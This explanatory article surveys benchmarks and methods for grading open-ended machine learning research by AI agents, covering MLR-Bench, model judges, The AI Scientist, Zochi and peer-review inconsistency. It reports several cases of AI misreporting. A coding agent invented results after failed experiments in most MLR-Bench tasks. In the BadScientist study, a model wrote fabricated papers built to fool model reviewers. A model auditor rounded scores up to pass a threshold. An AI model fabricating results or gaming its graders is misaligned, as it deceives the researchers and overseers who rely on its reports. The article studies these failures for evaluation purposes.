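# Open-ended machine learning research environments without fixed correct answers

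## What makes a machine learning research task open-ended

An open-ended machine learning research environment is a test setting in which an AI system must decide what to investigate, design and run experiments, and report its findings, with no answer key or single score that determines how well it did. Most machine learning experiments run entirely on computers, so an AI system can in principle carry out a whole project without a laboratory. Interest in measuring this ability has grown because many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence on that point thin. Part of the reason is that such research is hard to grade, because graders have no reference answer for a question nobody has answered yet.

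### Agents, environments and graders

The system under test is usually an agent, meaning a language model that acts over many steps by writing code, running experiments and using tools. A language model on its own only produces text, so engineers surround it with a scaffold, also called a harness. This software gives the model tools, memory, a loop that feeds back the result of each action, and sometimes subagents (further model instances that take on part of the job). The choice of scaffold can change results substantially. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. The model earned a medal in 8.7% of attempts with a scaffold built for such contests, compared with 0.8% and 4.4% with two general-purpose scaffolds.

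The environment consists of the task, the data, the machines, the budget and the grading rules. In that 2024 study, it included a contest description, a dataset, a machine with one GPU, a 24-hour limit, and a tool that checked a submission's format without revealing its score. The trajectory is the full record of a run, including the agent's messages, code, commands and logs. It often helps explain a poor result when the final submission does not. From the trajectories in their study, Chan and colleagues found that agents in the two general-purpose scaffolds tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, although they had been instructed to keep improving for the full day.

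When no program can compute a score, graders often use a rubric, a list of specific questions about the submission. A language model that grades another system's output is called a model judge. Chan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as a judge to look for cheating. It read the code and logs of medal-winning runs and answered three questions, including whether the agent had written its predictions by hand instead of training a model to make them. On that question, it flagged 14.1% of the winning submissions from one model, o1-preview, but human reviewers rejected every flag. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, and later judges are much stronger, but it made these errors on a narrow factual question, and judging whether a paper is good science is harder.

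### From a fixed score to a free choice of topic

Research tasks differ in how much they leave to the agent, and the same problem, such as label noise, can be set with more or less freedom. Labels are the answers attached to training examples, such as the word "cat" attached to a photograph, and label noise means that some of them are wrong. A neural network trained on noisy labels can memorise the errors and then perform worse on clean data, so researchers look for training methods that are robust to the errors.

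In the most restricted version, the agent chooses only the solution. For example, the designers might supply a training set in which 30% of the labels are wrong, hold back a test set with correct labels, and ask for the highest possible accuracy on it. The agent may delete suspicious examples, average several networks or change the training procedure, and a program then computes one number. This is a fixed-metric task, meaning that a measure chosen in advance scores it automatically. MLE-bench uses tasks of this kind. Each is a Kaggle contest with its own metric, and the graders award medals by placing the agent's score on the human leaderboard. RE-Bench also uses automatic scoring, for agents and human experts working under time limits on seven research-engineering problems. In Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, from September 2026, agents spend 24 hours on each of 29 tasks and see a validation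 score after every submission. The ranking is based on a hidden test score, averaged over the whole run so that early gains count for more.

In tasks like these, a program can check everything the designers asked for, but it cannot determine why the accuracy rose. A better idea, a longer search over settings, or a larger network can each produce the same gain.

In *MLS-Bench*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to isolate the better idea by letting the agent change only the method for one component. One of their 140 tasks is a version of the label-noise problem with deliberately flipped labels. The agent may write a new loss function (the formula that measures a network's errors during training and so guides what it learns) or a rule for weighting examples, but it cannot change anything else. The new loss or rule has to work on three pairings of network and image dataset, and it is compared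 with four existing losses. In tasks where the agent can alter the model itself, a limit on trainable parameters stops it from winning by making the model bigger.

The scoring is strict about generality. For each metric, the worst existing method sets the zero point and the best one sits at 0.5. The designers average the metrics within a setting and then take the geometric mean across the *K* settings:

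S_task = (S₁ × S₂ × … × S_K)^(1/K)

A method that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0 in three settings therefore gets 0, where an ordinary average would give it 0.4.

Even so, a program can check only whether the method performs well across these settings, not whether the agent invented anything. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the existing methods available to them and presented the result as new. Few components were actually new, and agents usually gave no reason why those should help.

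In a side experiment in the same study, Lyu and colleagues gave agents a little more freedom. On five tasks that involved training language models from scratch, agents could use part of their computing budget for trial runs, choosing the model sizes and amounts of data themselves. Of the five models tested, only GPT-5.4 improved, and performance generally fell. The experiment covered only five tasks, and newer models have since appeared, but the result suggests that choosing informative experiments is a different skill from writing a good method.

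A task mainly tests that skill when its designers fix the question and leave the experiments to the agent. For label noise, the question might be whether robust losses help because the network ignores wrong labels or because it learns all difficult examples more slowly, including correctly labelled ones. The agent must then decide which datasets to use, what kind of noise to add, what to measure and what comparison would distinguish the two explanations. Two competent agents could run quite different experiments and report different numbers without either being wrong. A program can still confirm that the code runs and returns the figures in the paper, but it cannot judge whether those figures bear on the question or whether the conclusion follows from them. Kirgis and colleagues argue more generally that an agent cannot rely on step-by-step improvement of a score to choose candidate hypotheses,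 decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that an approach has failed and start over. They propose shadow evaluations instead, in which researchers grade an agent's attempt at the central question of their own unpublished paper.

A single benchmark can include both tasks with a fixed metric and tasks that supply only a question. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 follow-up directions that scientists proposed for their own papers, most of them from US national laboratories. The goal of some is to improve on a known measure, for example by reconstructing functions faster than existing strategies do. About half are exploratory and have no single number to improve, such as finding where a plasma physics theory stops predicting the simulations, or how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails.

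At the next level, the designers name only a topic, such as learning from noisy labels, and let the agent pick the question. One agent might ask whether large pretrained models suffer less from label noise, another whether human annotators' mistakes do more damage than random ones. The evaluator can no longer write a rubric about particular quantities before the run, because nobody knows which quantities will matter. A program also cannot determine whether the question was worth asking or whether earlier work had already answered it. Weak papers are harder to diagnose too because, as Lee and colleagues observe, the fault may lie in the idea, the execution or both. *MLR-Bench* (2025) is at this level. Its agents write papers on workshop topics, and language models grade them.

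An agent with complete freedom receives no topic either, only an instruction to contribute something of value to machine learning. It might choose to study label noise after noticing mislabelled photographs in a dataset it was using for another purpose. Until the run ends, the evaluator does not know which earlier work to compare the result with or which experts could judge it. Conferences already handle submissions that nobody specified in advance, and the developers of two paper-writing systems, The AI Scientist and Zochi, used conference peer review to evaluate their systems' papers.

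### Correctness, novelty and significance

When a numerical metric no longer decides how good the work is, graders have to state their criteria. Reviewers at machine learning conferences score several qualities separately, and the three that matter most here are correctness, novelty and significance. A paper can score differently on each. The experts who graded for Kirgis and colleagues gave one agent's paper 3 out of 4 for originality but only 2 each for quality and significance.

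A finding is correct when the paper truthfully reports what the researchers did and its conclusions follow from that work. Truthfulness is easier to check, using the code, the logs and, where possible, a rerun of the code to see whether it reproduces the results. Lee and colleagues put such requirements into a separate integrity rubric, which covers faults that make a submission untrustworthy whatever it reports, such as results that nobody can trace to the logs. Whether the conclusions follow depends on the study's design. Suppose an agent trains once on one dataset, measures a three-point gain from its new loss, and reports that the loss makes training robust to label noise. Even if the measurement is accurate, supporting the claim would still require repeated runs, other datasets and other kinds of noise.

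A fixed-metric task assesses a small part of machine learning research very well. Bespoke Labs, for example, compare the validation scores that agents could see and optimise with hidden test scores, which shows how much of a gain carries over to unseen data. This comparison provides evidence of how well the software performs, but it doesn't test whether the agent's explanation of that performance is right.

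A result is novel if nobody had already established it, but checking this requires a comparison with earlier work that can never be complete. Copying is the only aspect of novelty that software can check reasonably well. Chan and colleagues compared each agent's code with the 50 leading public solutions to the same contest and found no submission above their threshold of 60% similarity. But an agent can implement an old idea in new code. To address this, Lyu and colleagues measured how closely the agent's code in each run resembled each existing method, and used those similarities to weight the methods' scores. Agents tended to score higher when their code resembled better methods, and the pattern was clearest for the weaker models. This is fair evidence that the models relied on what they had seen, but determining whether a particular loss function is new still takes someone who knows the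 literature on label noise.

A result is significant if it should change what other researchers do or believe. A new loss that adds a tenth of a point on one small dataset might be correct and novel, but hardly anyone would have reason to use it. Tests on larger models and different data give partial evidence of significance, since a method that works only where its inventor tried it is of little use to others. Fuller evidence comes years later, when other people have built on the work or ignored it. This delay affected how Lee and colleagues chose papers for agents to extend. They could require that papers published in 2024 or earlier be well cited in their field, but papers submitted in 2026 were too new for citation counts to be informative, so for those they relied on the judgement of the scientists involved. Anyone who grades an agent's paper in the week it appears also lacks citation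 evidence.

### Two meanings of the same label

Researchers use "open-ended" in two senses, and the same benchmark can be open-ended in one and closed in the other. In the looser sense, a task is open-ended if the agent can try many approaches and keep improving, even though a fixed score decides the result. Bespoke Labs call all 29 of their tasks open-ended while giving each one a specific metric to optimise, and they contrast such tasks with ones that an agent passes or fails. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) describes MLE-bench as targeting an open-ended scientific workflow, although the benchmark's contests have metrics and leaderboards. Lyu and colleagues cite RE-Bench as an example of open-ended scientific research, whereas Kirgis and colleagues list it among automatically verifiable tasks.

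In the stricter sense, a task is open-ended if the agent must decide at least part of what counts as progress, and if either no reference answer exists or the agent never sees one. The label-noise problem becomes open-ended in this sense when the instruction changes from raising a given accuracy to finding out why robust losses work. The stricter sense is more useful for evaluation because it identifies tasks where a high score is not enough to show that the agent did the job.

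Researchers can know exactly how a benchmark works and still disagree about how to classify it. The MLR-Bench paper describes the benchmark as a test of open-ended research, but Kirgis and colleagues place it among automatically verifiable tasks, next to MLE-bench and RE-Bench, because they separate machine grading from human grading and a model grades MLR-Bench submissions using a rubric. Lee and colleagues consider what the grader can compare a submission with. They discuss MLR-Bench as an attempt to evaluate research without an anchor, meaning a published result, a record of human performance or a reference solution to grade against. MLR-Bench is open-ended by this stricter definition, since its agents choose their own questions and the grader therefore has no anchor for their papers. Its grading is still automatic, so its scores can be no more trustworthy than the model that assigns them.

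## MLR-Bench, where language models grade papers on workshop topics

Researchers at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Santa Barbara built *MLR-Bench* to measure how well agents take a machine learning project from a topic to a finished paper. They took the topics from workshops, the smaller meetings attached to the field's main conferences. A workshop's call for papers suits this purpose because it describes an area of interest without setting a specific question. They went through three years of workshops at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, dropped duplicates and calls that were incomplete or too specialised, and turned the rest into 201 tasks.

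### From a workshop call to a paper

A project has four stages. First, a model reads the workshop description and writes an idea of at most 200 words. For a workshop on trust in language models, one model proposed TrustPath, a system that would point out likely errors in a language model's answer and explain them to the user. In the second stage, a version of GPT-4o with web search looks for related papers, and the first model expands its idea into a proposal of about 2,000 words. In the third, a coding agent writes and runs the experiments. In the fourth, a model that can read figures writes the paper.

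MLR-Bench tests agents in two ways. A staged run scores each stage separately and gives every model the same input, so a model's weak idea does not lower its proposal score. In an end-to-end run, the agent starts with only the workshop description and must produce a paper. The model being tested handles the idea, the proposal and the writing, but in the original tests Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran the experiments for every model. The end-to-end scores therefore compare models mostly on planning and writing.

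MLR-Bench uses its full set of 201 tasks only to test ideas and proposals. Because experiments are expensive, it tests the later stages on ten hand-picked tasks. All ten come from ICLR 2025 workshops, and seven concern trustworthy AI.

The grader, MLR-Judge, uses two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which each score the work from 1 to 10 on a rubric. The final score is the average of the two. The rubric varies by stage and includes, for example, feasibility for ideas and proposals, and completeness for experiments and written papers. An end-to-end paper receives scores for clarity, novelty, soundness and significance, plus an overall score that a single serious weakness can lower. The designers treat an overall score of 6 as the threshold for acceptance. For end-to-end papers, the judge also receives the agent's code, and the rubric covers whether the results are real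 or fake.

### Scores in 2025 and since

The designers tested five models from 2025 (o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B) and the much smaller Ministral-8B from 2024. The writing and end-to-end tests used only the first three.

| Stage | Tasks | Tested | Average overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 201 | six models | 7.68 to 8.11 |
| Proposal | 201 | six models | 7.50 to 8.17 |
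| Experiment | 10 | Claude Code | no higher than 7.0 from either judge |
| Writing, from supplied results | 10 | three models | 5.90 to 6.60 |
| End to end | 10 | three models | 3.75 to 4.70 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best end-to-end score. All three models scored well on clarity (7.40 to 7.75) and fairly well on novelty, but lower on soundness (3.35 to 4.05).

The high scores for ideas and proposals are hard to interpret. Ministral-8B came within half a point of the best models on ideas, which could mean plausible ideas are easy to write or that the judges cannot tell good ones from ordinary ones. The proposal scores point to the second explanation, at least for one judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an overall score of exactly 8 to all 201 proposals by o4-mini and to all 201 of its own.

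Newer models have not clearly solved the end-to-end tasks. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) repeated the ten tasks using MLR-Agent, the benchmark's simple scaffold, which scored 3.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.62 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.42 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Four different judges graded these papers, so the scores are not comparable with those from 2025, and even newer models have since appeared. Woo and colleagues were also promoting their own competing system, which scored only 5.05.

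### Agreement with human reviewers

MLR-Bench tested its judge against ten people who had reviewed for major machine learning conferences. Two of them independently graded each paper with the judge's rubric. The gaps between the judge's score and a human's were then compared with the gaps between the two humans' scores, using a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be larger than in the other. The gaps did not differ significantly on any of the five scores. The paper concludes that the judge agrees with a human reviewer about as well as another human does.

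This support is limited because a test can miss a difference when the sample is small, and human reviewers disagree so much that matching their level of agreement is a low bar. *The AI Scientist* (2024) made an early version of the same argument and also relied on this low bar. Its automated reviewer predicted the decisions on 500 ICLR 2022 submissions with a balanced accuracy of 65%, against 66% for humans. The correlation between its scores and the average human score was only 0.18, but that was still higher than the 0.14 correlation between two individual human reviewers.

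Averaging also hides how much MLR-Bench's two judges disagree. For o4-mini's end-to-end papers, Gemini's average overall score was 2.2 and Claude's was 5.7, and the benchmark reports the mean, 3.95. The judges can even disagree about which system is better. When the designers compared MLR-Agent with AI Scientist-v2, another system that writes papers, Gemini scored AI Scientist-v2 higher, 5.0 to 2.2, while Claude scored MLR-Agent higher, 5.7 to 3.5.

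A more basic problem is that the human reviewers received the code but, according to the designers, concentrated on the paper. A model's agreement with them therefore does not show that the experiments took place. If an agent invents a plausible table of results, a person and a model can both give the paper the same high score.

### Invented results

In eight of the ten tasks, Claude Code reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data instead of the experiments it was supposed to run. The benchmark's widely cited figure of 80% comes from this result. MLR-Judge identified these cases from the code and execution logs and caught more of them than the human reviewers did. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) cites the finding as a reason for graders to inspect how experiments were run.

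In one case, a human reviewer suspected a problem because the paper reported unrealistic values of R², which measures how much of the variation in the data a model explains. The judge found the problem in the code. The designers saw in the log that the agent had failed to get the experiment running and had generated simulated results instead. Another reviewer noticed that a random baseline scored 0.65 in a test where it should have scored about 0.5.

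The designers trace many of these cases to failed runs, such as those caused by runtime errors or missing software. They suspect that the agent had learned to favour output that looks complete over admitting failure. It invented results even though its instructions prohibited fake data. The same instructions required scripts that ran without errors, figures with data in them and tables comparing methods, but did not explain what to do if an experiment could not be finished. This may have encouraged the agent to invent results, but the designers report no comparison with a prompt that allowed it to stop and report a failure.

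The 80% figure describes one coding agent from 2025 on ten hand-picked tasks. Even if the tasks had been a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval around eight out of ten would run from about 44% to 97%. A second analysis in the same study suggests the problem extends beyond one scaffold. Model judges looked for factual faults in papers by MLR-Agent and AI Scientist-v2, and human annotators checked the evidence. For each system, more than half of the tasks involved faked results, and more than half involved methods the paper described but the code did not implement. The annotators mostly checked what the judges had flagged, so they could have missed other cases.

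A more recent paper, *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), examined 256 numerical claims in 18 papers from *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark built from scientists' follow-up questions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files, but they came from a different experiment, metric or run. An automated check that only searched the files for each reported value would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

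### Papers written to deceive

A judge that reads only the paper cannot check it against logs. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested how such judges handle papers with no experiments behind them. They had GPT-5 invent data, draw figures from it and write complete papers using five strategies, such as claiming extraordinary gains, choosing flattering comparisons or hiding a gap in a proof. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed the papers.

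To decide what counted as acceptance, the researchers ran the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. They set a strict threshold of 7, which brought the reviewers' acceptance rate as close as possible to the conference's 32%. They also set a looser threshold of 6.67, above which a paper had at least an even chance of being accepted by the conference. Papers that claimed extraordinary gains passed the strict threshold 67% of the time and the looser one 82%. Even papers that used the least successful strategy, flattering comparisons, passed the strict threshold 32% of the time, about the same rate at which the conference accepted real submissions.

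The reviewers sometimes recommended papers they had flagged as problematic. Depending on the strategy, o3 flagged integrity concerns in 26% to 51% of the papers, but it gave between a quarter and half of those papers a passing score. The other two models flagged such concerns in at most about 8% of papers.

Instructing the models to look for fabrication did not fix this. On a mixed set of 100 real and fabricated papers, the instruction increased the share of papers with a flagged concern from 57% to 86%, but acceptances at the strict threshold also rose from 28% to 44%. When o3's only task was to detect fabrication, it caught 98% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 84% of the real ones.

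Larger panels do not help much either, although the mathematics might seem to promise it. Jiang and colleagues derive a limit on the probability that random variation between reviews leads a panel to the wrong verdict:

Pr(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−*M*γ² / (2σ² + ⅔(*b* − *a*)γ))

Here *M* is the number of independent reviewers, γ is the distance between the paper's expected score and the threshold, σ² is the variance of a single review, and scores run from *a* to *b*. The limit shrinks quickly as *M* grows. But a verdict counts as wrong only if it differs from the one the panel's expected score would give. If the typical reviewer believes a fabricated paper, adding reviewers makes the panel more likely to accept it.

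The experiment was deliberately hard on the model reviewers, which read each paper once and had no code, logs or literature search. Stronger models have since been released. No human reviewers graded the same fabricated papers, so the study cannot show that people would have done better.

### What model judges do well

One practical reason to use model judges is the volume of work to grade. In MLR-Bench, six models produced 2,412 ideas and proposals, more than most research groups could pay experts to read. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, in which a system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day for less than $1 each. The system examined each paper in several passes, could run code and search the web, and criticised its own draft review before finishing.

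Authors and committee members who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a five-point scale. Respondents also thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. About half of the committee members who answered said the AI reviews missed points a human would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary, so the respondents may not be typical.

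An AI reviewer can also raise about as many of a human reviewer's points as a second human does. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a human reviewer had raised, compared with 25.8% for a second human. However, the AI reviewers resembled each other more than the humans did. On a separate measure of overlap, pairs of AI reviewers scored 21.0% and pairs of humans 3.1%, so a panel of models offers less variety of opinion than a human panel of the same size.

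A model can apply one rubric consistently to thousands of papers, but the standard may shift when the model changes. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) used a model to rate the quality of peer reviews and found that the ratings were stable with a fixed prompt. Agreement across model versions was only 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 agent-written papers with a different model and scaffold. The second judge ranked the agents' vendors in the same order as the first but passed twice as many papers.

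Two other studies give reasons for caution about these scores. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge and human experts compared pairs of research reports written by AI systems and agreed 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. *LitReview Arena* (2026) rated literature reviews using Elo, which is computed from wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but on overall usefulness an uncalibrated model judge rated them at 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts at 2,490. A judge with that bias might still be useful for comparing agents with each other, but not for deciding whether they write as well as people.

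These results support using models to find faults more strongly than they support letting models assign grades. The AAAI system gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a test with faults planted in packages of research material. A model auditor flagged one kind of planted fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but did not lower the relevant score as far as the rubric required. In 17 of the 23 packages, it also rounded the overall score up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. The study recommends that models list the faults and that a fixed rule turn the list into a verdict. Such a rule still depends on the model finding the faults, and Woo and colleagues cite evidence that even the best models detect fewer than half of the real discrepancies between papers and their code.

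## The AI Scientist and Zochi, judged by conference peer review

Two companies have used peer reviewers at machine learning conferences to test AI systems that write research papers. Sakana AI submitted papers by its system, The AI Scientist, to a workshop at ICLR 2025. Intology submitted a paper by its system, Zochi, to the main programme of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing.

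### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes two versions of The AI Scientist. The 2024 version starts from a template, which is working code that a person has written for a simple experiment, such as training a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system proposes variations on the experiment, scores each idea for interest, novelty and feasibility, and drops any that look too similar to papers in a literature database. It then plans up to five experiments and runs them in order. If the code crashes, a coding assistant receives the error message and has up to four attempts to fix it. The system keeps notes on the results and uses them to write a paper in the standard conference format.

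Templates limited what the first version could study, because someone had to write a new one for each topic. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), running experiments in a fixed order also led to short-sighted research. The second version therefore begins with a proposal that resembles a paper's abstract and writes its own code. It works in four stages: building a prototype, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which ones matter.

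Within each stage, the system runs a tree search in which each node is an experiment script and its results. The system runs several nodes in parallel and marks a node as buggy if the code crashes or if a model that can read images detects problems in the figures. It may then try to repair a buggy node or extend a working one that a language model rates as promising. The best node becomes the starting point for the next stage. The system also repeats the best experiments with different random seeds to measure how much the results vary.

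Both versions score finished papers with an automated reviewer, whose balanced accuracy roughly matched people's in 2024. It did so again on ICLR papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. But balanced accuracy averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so it can hide which kind of error a reviewer makes. The automated reviewer is much more lenient than people. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in a NeurIPS experiment. Lu and colleagues also use its scores to argue that The AI Scientist's papers improve with newer models and more computing power. That trend may be real, but the scores are weak evidence that any given paper deserves acceptance.

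### The workshop trial at ICLR 2025

Sakana AI sought human reviews from a workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which welcomes negative results. The workshop's organisers and ICLR's leadership gave permission. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers.

Yamada and colleagues made several choices before the reviewers saw anything. They gave the system the workshop's theme and received about twenty ideas, then changed the prompt to encourage more practical topics and received about twenty more. From these they picked three ideas, ran the whole process several times for each, and submitted the best manuscript on each. Nobody edited the text, code or results of the chosen manuscripts.

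One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. Sakana AI withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed to do in advance. The organisers told the researchers that they would in all likelihood have accepted it, but Sakana AI acknowledges in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organisers never carried out the final review, in which they could have rejected the paper despite its scores.

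The paper used made-up arithmetic expressions to test a way to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. The method penalized large changes between the representations of successive symbols during training. The penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes made training worse. Reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result but wanted a better explanation of why the idea should have worked.

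Yamada and colleagues found more serious problems when they examined the code. The training and test sets overlapped by about 57%, so the reported accuracy could partly reflect memorised examples. The paper was also unclear about which part of the network the penalty affected. It applied to the input representations, but a reader could easily think it applied to the hidden state, the network's running memory of the sequence. The researchers had permission to publish two of the reviews. One of these reviewers made this mistake, and neither mentioned the overlap. The other reported a confidence of 2, a rating for people who quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

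The paper also had smaller errors. One figure contradicted the paper's claims about which network performed better, and the paper credited a well-known type of network to the wrong source. The researchers still thought the paper was good enough for a workshop, but judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard.

### Zochi at ACL 2025

ACL's main programme is much harder to get into. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for it, or about one in five. Most of what is known about Zochi's paper comes from Intology's announcement, *Zochi publishes a paper*, in which the company also promoted an upcoming release of the system.

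By this account, people supplied only a general research area, the security of language models. Zochi then searched the literature, chose an approach, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper. Intology's staff made the figures, formatted citations and corrected minor errors. They also checked all the results and code before submission, and they wrote the reply to the reviewers without using Zochi.

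The last two steps, the code check and the rebuttal, make it harder to credit the acceptance to Zochi alone. Yamada and colleagues found the overlapping data in their own system's paper by carefully checking the code, and a good rebuttal can settle a reviewer's doubts. Zochi was also improving on an earlier version of the work that had already passed review at an ICLR workshop.

Intology reports that the paper scored 4 in the meta-review, a senior reviewer's summary of the individual reviews, which it says placed the paper in the top 8.2% of submissions. If the company's description of the process is accurate, this is better evidence of research ability than the workshop result, although it concerns a single paper that people had checked and chosen.

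### Why use conference reviewers at all?

The main advantage of peer review is that it applies the same test to AI and human papers. The developers of an AI system do not write the criteria or choose the graders, and researchers who have never heard of the system know what an acceptance means. Lu and colleagues compare their trial to a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person.

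Blinding makes the comparison fairer because reviewers who don't know which papers came from a machine cannot easily mark them down for it, or give them credit for being impressive for a machine. Researchers who grade an agent's attempt at their own unpublished work know its origin, so either bias can affect their grades. The blinding at the workshop was imperfect, since reviewers knew about the trial and could look for signs of machine writing, but it still hid the origin of each paper.

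Reviewers are also volunteers, and companies have not always asked for their help. According to TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025), Intology and another startup, Autoscience, did not tell ICLR that they were submitting AI-generated papers to its workshops. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a computer scientist at UC San Diego, objected that nobody had agreed to evaluate these systems for free. Another researcher, Ashwinee Panda, said he and his fellow organisers had turned down Sakana AI's request to run its trial at their workshop.

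Such trials may become harder to run and interpret. ICLR 2026 barred purely AI-written papers from its main conference, its senior workshop chair said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. Language models may also be writing some of the reviews. The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs* describes authors who withdrew their papers from the same conference because they believed language models had written the reviews.

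### Two committees, one paper

Even when people read the papers, the decisions depend heavily on which reviewers are assigned. The NeurIPS conference measured this in 2014 by sending about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted.

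*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The two committees reached different decisions on 23.0% of papers, compared with the 35.1% expected if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. When one rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9% of the time.

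The committees agreed less often on more selective decisions. One recommended 29 papers for talks or special recognition and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This is a reason not to read much into Zochi's place in the top 8.2%, although ACL's reviewers may agree more or less often than those at NeurIPS.

Cortes and Lawrence explain the disagreement with a simple model of the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i*:

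score = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *f*ᵢ is the quality on which reviewers agree, *b*ⱼ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and *e*ᵢⱼ is that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. Fitting the model to about 6,000 scores from 2014 gave a variance of 1.28 for shared quality and 1.27 for personal opinion, so about half of the variation that remains after correcting for reviewers' generosity is individual opinion.

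Cortes and Lawrence also looked at how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations, but among rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying strong ones. Acceptance of an AI system's paper is therefore reasonable evidence that the paper was not obviously bad, but weak evidence that the work is significant.

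### The papers that nobody hears about

A developer can also get an acceptance by submitting enough papers. If each paper has a probability *p* of acceptance and the decisions are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* papers gets in is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each paper has a 30% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 66% for three papers and 97% for ten. Even if a developer submitted ten weak papers, each with the 14.9% chance of a previously rejected NeurIPS paper, the chance that at least one would be accepted is about 80%. Papers from the same system may share weaknesses, which would make the decisions less independent and lower these figures somewhat.

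One announced acceptance is therefore hard to interpret without the number of rejections, which outsiders often cannot find. In 2021, for example, NeurIPS kept the reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors chose to release them. Sakana AI disclosed both of its rejected papers, and Lu and colleagues state that they submitted to no other venue. Intology says it submitted only one paper, which it considered valuable enough to publish, but does not say how many of Zochi's papers it chose not to submit.

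One acceptance from three submissions looks modest for a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. Three typical papers would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, and on average about two would have been accepted. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could match one acceptance in three at such a venue.

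The one-in-three acceptance rate also doesn't measure how often The AI Scientist writes an acceptable paper, because people had already picked the most promising ideas and manuscripts. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one successful paper, not how often it would. Measuring the rate would have required submitting a random sample of its output, but they submitted only three papers to avoid overloading the reviewers.

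### A conference for AI authors

In October 2025, researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, an online conference for AI-led papers from any science. The main author had to be an AI system, although people could be co-authors. Authors also had to state how much of the work AI had done at each stage, from forming the hypothesis to writing the paper.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored every complete paper from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48 papers based on both the AI and human reviews.

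Authors reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. This suggests human involvement improved the papers, though the authors estimated AI's share of the work themselves and may have given people a larger role in the projects they cared about most.

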